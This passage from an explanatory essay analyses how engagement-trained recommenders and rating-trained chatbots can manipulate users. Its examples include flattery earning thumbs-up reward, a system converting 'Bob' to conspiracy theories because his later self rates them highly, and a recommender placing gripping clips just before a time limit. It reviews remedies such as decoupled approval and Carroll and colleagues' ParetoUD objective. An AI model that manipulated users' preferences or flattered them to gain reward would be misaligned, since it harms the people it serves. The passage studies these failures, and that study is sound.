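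Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest splitting the recommender into parts. The part that pursues the user's engagement would not use reinforcement learning, while parts that represent creators or society could still plan ahead. This is promising, but creators gain when viewers develop a taste for their videos, so a part that plans ahead for creators could also be rewarded for changing viewers. The split therefore works only if the creators' and society's rewards don't depend on the user's habits.

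### Changing the rewards that reach the person

Other measures, such as hiding like counts, leave the product's reward unchanged but alter what the person receives or how long she can keep receiving it. The meme experiment by Lindström and colleagues, in which people waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce, is only indirect evidence about hiding counts. Participants saw a low number, whereas a person who sees no number can still imagine a high one or count the notifications. Seeing a low number can also hurt, as the drop in adolescents' mood in the later meme experiment suggests. Hidden counts also remain in the company's logs, so a recommender rewarded for likes can keep choosing posts to get them.

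Batching notifications changes the reward schedule. Suppose twelve notifications reach our viewer at scattered times and she checks her phone forty times a day. At most twelve checks find something new, so under the learning rule the value of a check settles at no more than about 0.3. If the phone delivers the notifications in three batches, only three of the forty checks find anything new, and the value falls to 0.075. Under the choice rule used earlier, her chance of choosing the phone over a book she values at 0.2 then falls from 62% to 35%.

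This calculation treats a batch of four notifications as no more rewarding than one. If a batch were four times as rewarding, the average reward per check would still be 0.3 and her overall rate of checking might not change, though she could learn to save her checks for the delivery times. Making notifications more worthwhile may also increase checking over time. When Facebook experimented with sending only relevant notifications, the change seems to have brought people back more in the long run.

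Stopping points and limits make it easier to stop without making the content less appealing. A feed that pauses after twenty clips gives the viewer a moment to decide whether to continue, and a limit she sets in advance makes it harder to continue. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, limits removed a little under half of the 48 minutes a day that the researchers attributed to self-control problems. Limits also depend on people choosing to use them, and few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature.

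The recommender can still choose posts the same way within a time limit. If a user's limit is thirty minutes, it can fill all thirty with posts by strangers making false claims about vaccines. A recommender rewarded for return visits might even learn to place its most gripping clip just before the limit.

### Remedies that miss a flattering chatbot

If a company removes every notification, streak and like from its chatbot app but still trains the chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, flattery still earns reward whenever users prefer it. Even a user who never returns can reward flattery by rating an answer before leaving. Training the chatbot to maximize reward over a shorter horizon doesn't help either, because the flattering answer and its rating belong to the same step.

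Carroll and colleagues liken standard chatbot training on human ratings to letting a person's final self judge everything that happened. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so her rating already includes any effect the answer had on her. They argue that, without special measures, training may reward whatever persuades her, such as flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out.

One measure against this is *decoupled approval*, proposed by Uesato and others, which Farquhar and colleagues consider related to their own method. The chatbot gives the user one answer but learns from her rating of a different one. Decoupling can stop the chatbot from earning reward by changing the user, but not by exploiting tastes she already has. If its answer flatters her into a generous mood, she rates the other answer more highly, so the flattery earns no reward for improving her mood. But if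 she simply likes flattering answers, she will approve of them whenever they come up for rating.

The opposite mistake is to fix the system's training and ignore what the user is learning. If a company stopped training its companion chatbot, users' reactions could no longer change it. But a lonely man would still get a warm reply every evening and could still form a habit of seeking it.

### Whose judgement should count?

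Most of these remedies rely on some standard for what the person would want without the influence. A frozen model uses her tastes as they were on the day the engineers froze it. A path-specific objective needs a default, and a penalty needs a list of acceptable changes. Measures on the person's side also rely on such a standard. A time limit favours what she planned in the morning over what she wants at midnight, and a company that hides like counts assumes she is better off without them. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, since a year of watching random clips would also change a viewer.

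Carroll and colleagues tackle this problem directly by letting the person's reward function change along with the world. They write $\theta$ for her "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_\theta$ for how she judges events while in that state. The AI's action $a$ can affect both the world $s$ and the person:

$$T(s_{t+1},\,\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\,\theta_t,\,a_t)$$

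In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 now, but would score it at +100 once the theories had convinced him. If doing nothing scores 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's judgements as they occur will convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both the present and the converted Bob, because the present Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them, and the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

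The numbers can't tell us which Bob to trust. A child who hates piano practice and later loves it could have the same scores, and many people would side with the older child. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to change her into someone easier to please |
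| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in her first views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
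| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still lead her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

An AI that judges its actions by the user's original preferences can still push the user to act on them, even after they change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though the life wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

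The last objective in the table is the authors' own and the most cautious. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person expects it to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

ParetoUD picks a policy from this set that no change could make better for one version of the user without making it worse for another. It permits influence that every version welcomes, which might include a good tutor's. For Bob, though, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that caution alone makes alignment trivial, and that researchers also need a standard for judging changes in preference.

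Carroll and colleagues agree that designers can't avoid such judgements, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems might learn to make acceptable trade-offs. People do this when they help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of which preferences count.

Their cautious test is also less trivial for a feed than for Bob, if a company uses the present app as its baseline. Every version of our viewer, hooked or not, would probably want a button that looks as if it closes a clip to close it, so repairing the button should pass. Removing the hedge clip might not pass, because a viewer who had grown fond of watching neighbours fight would object.
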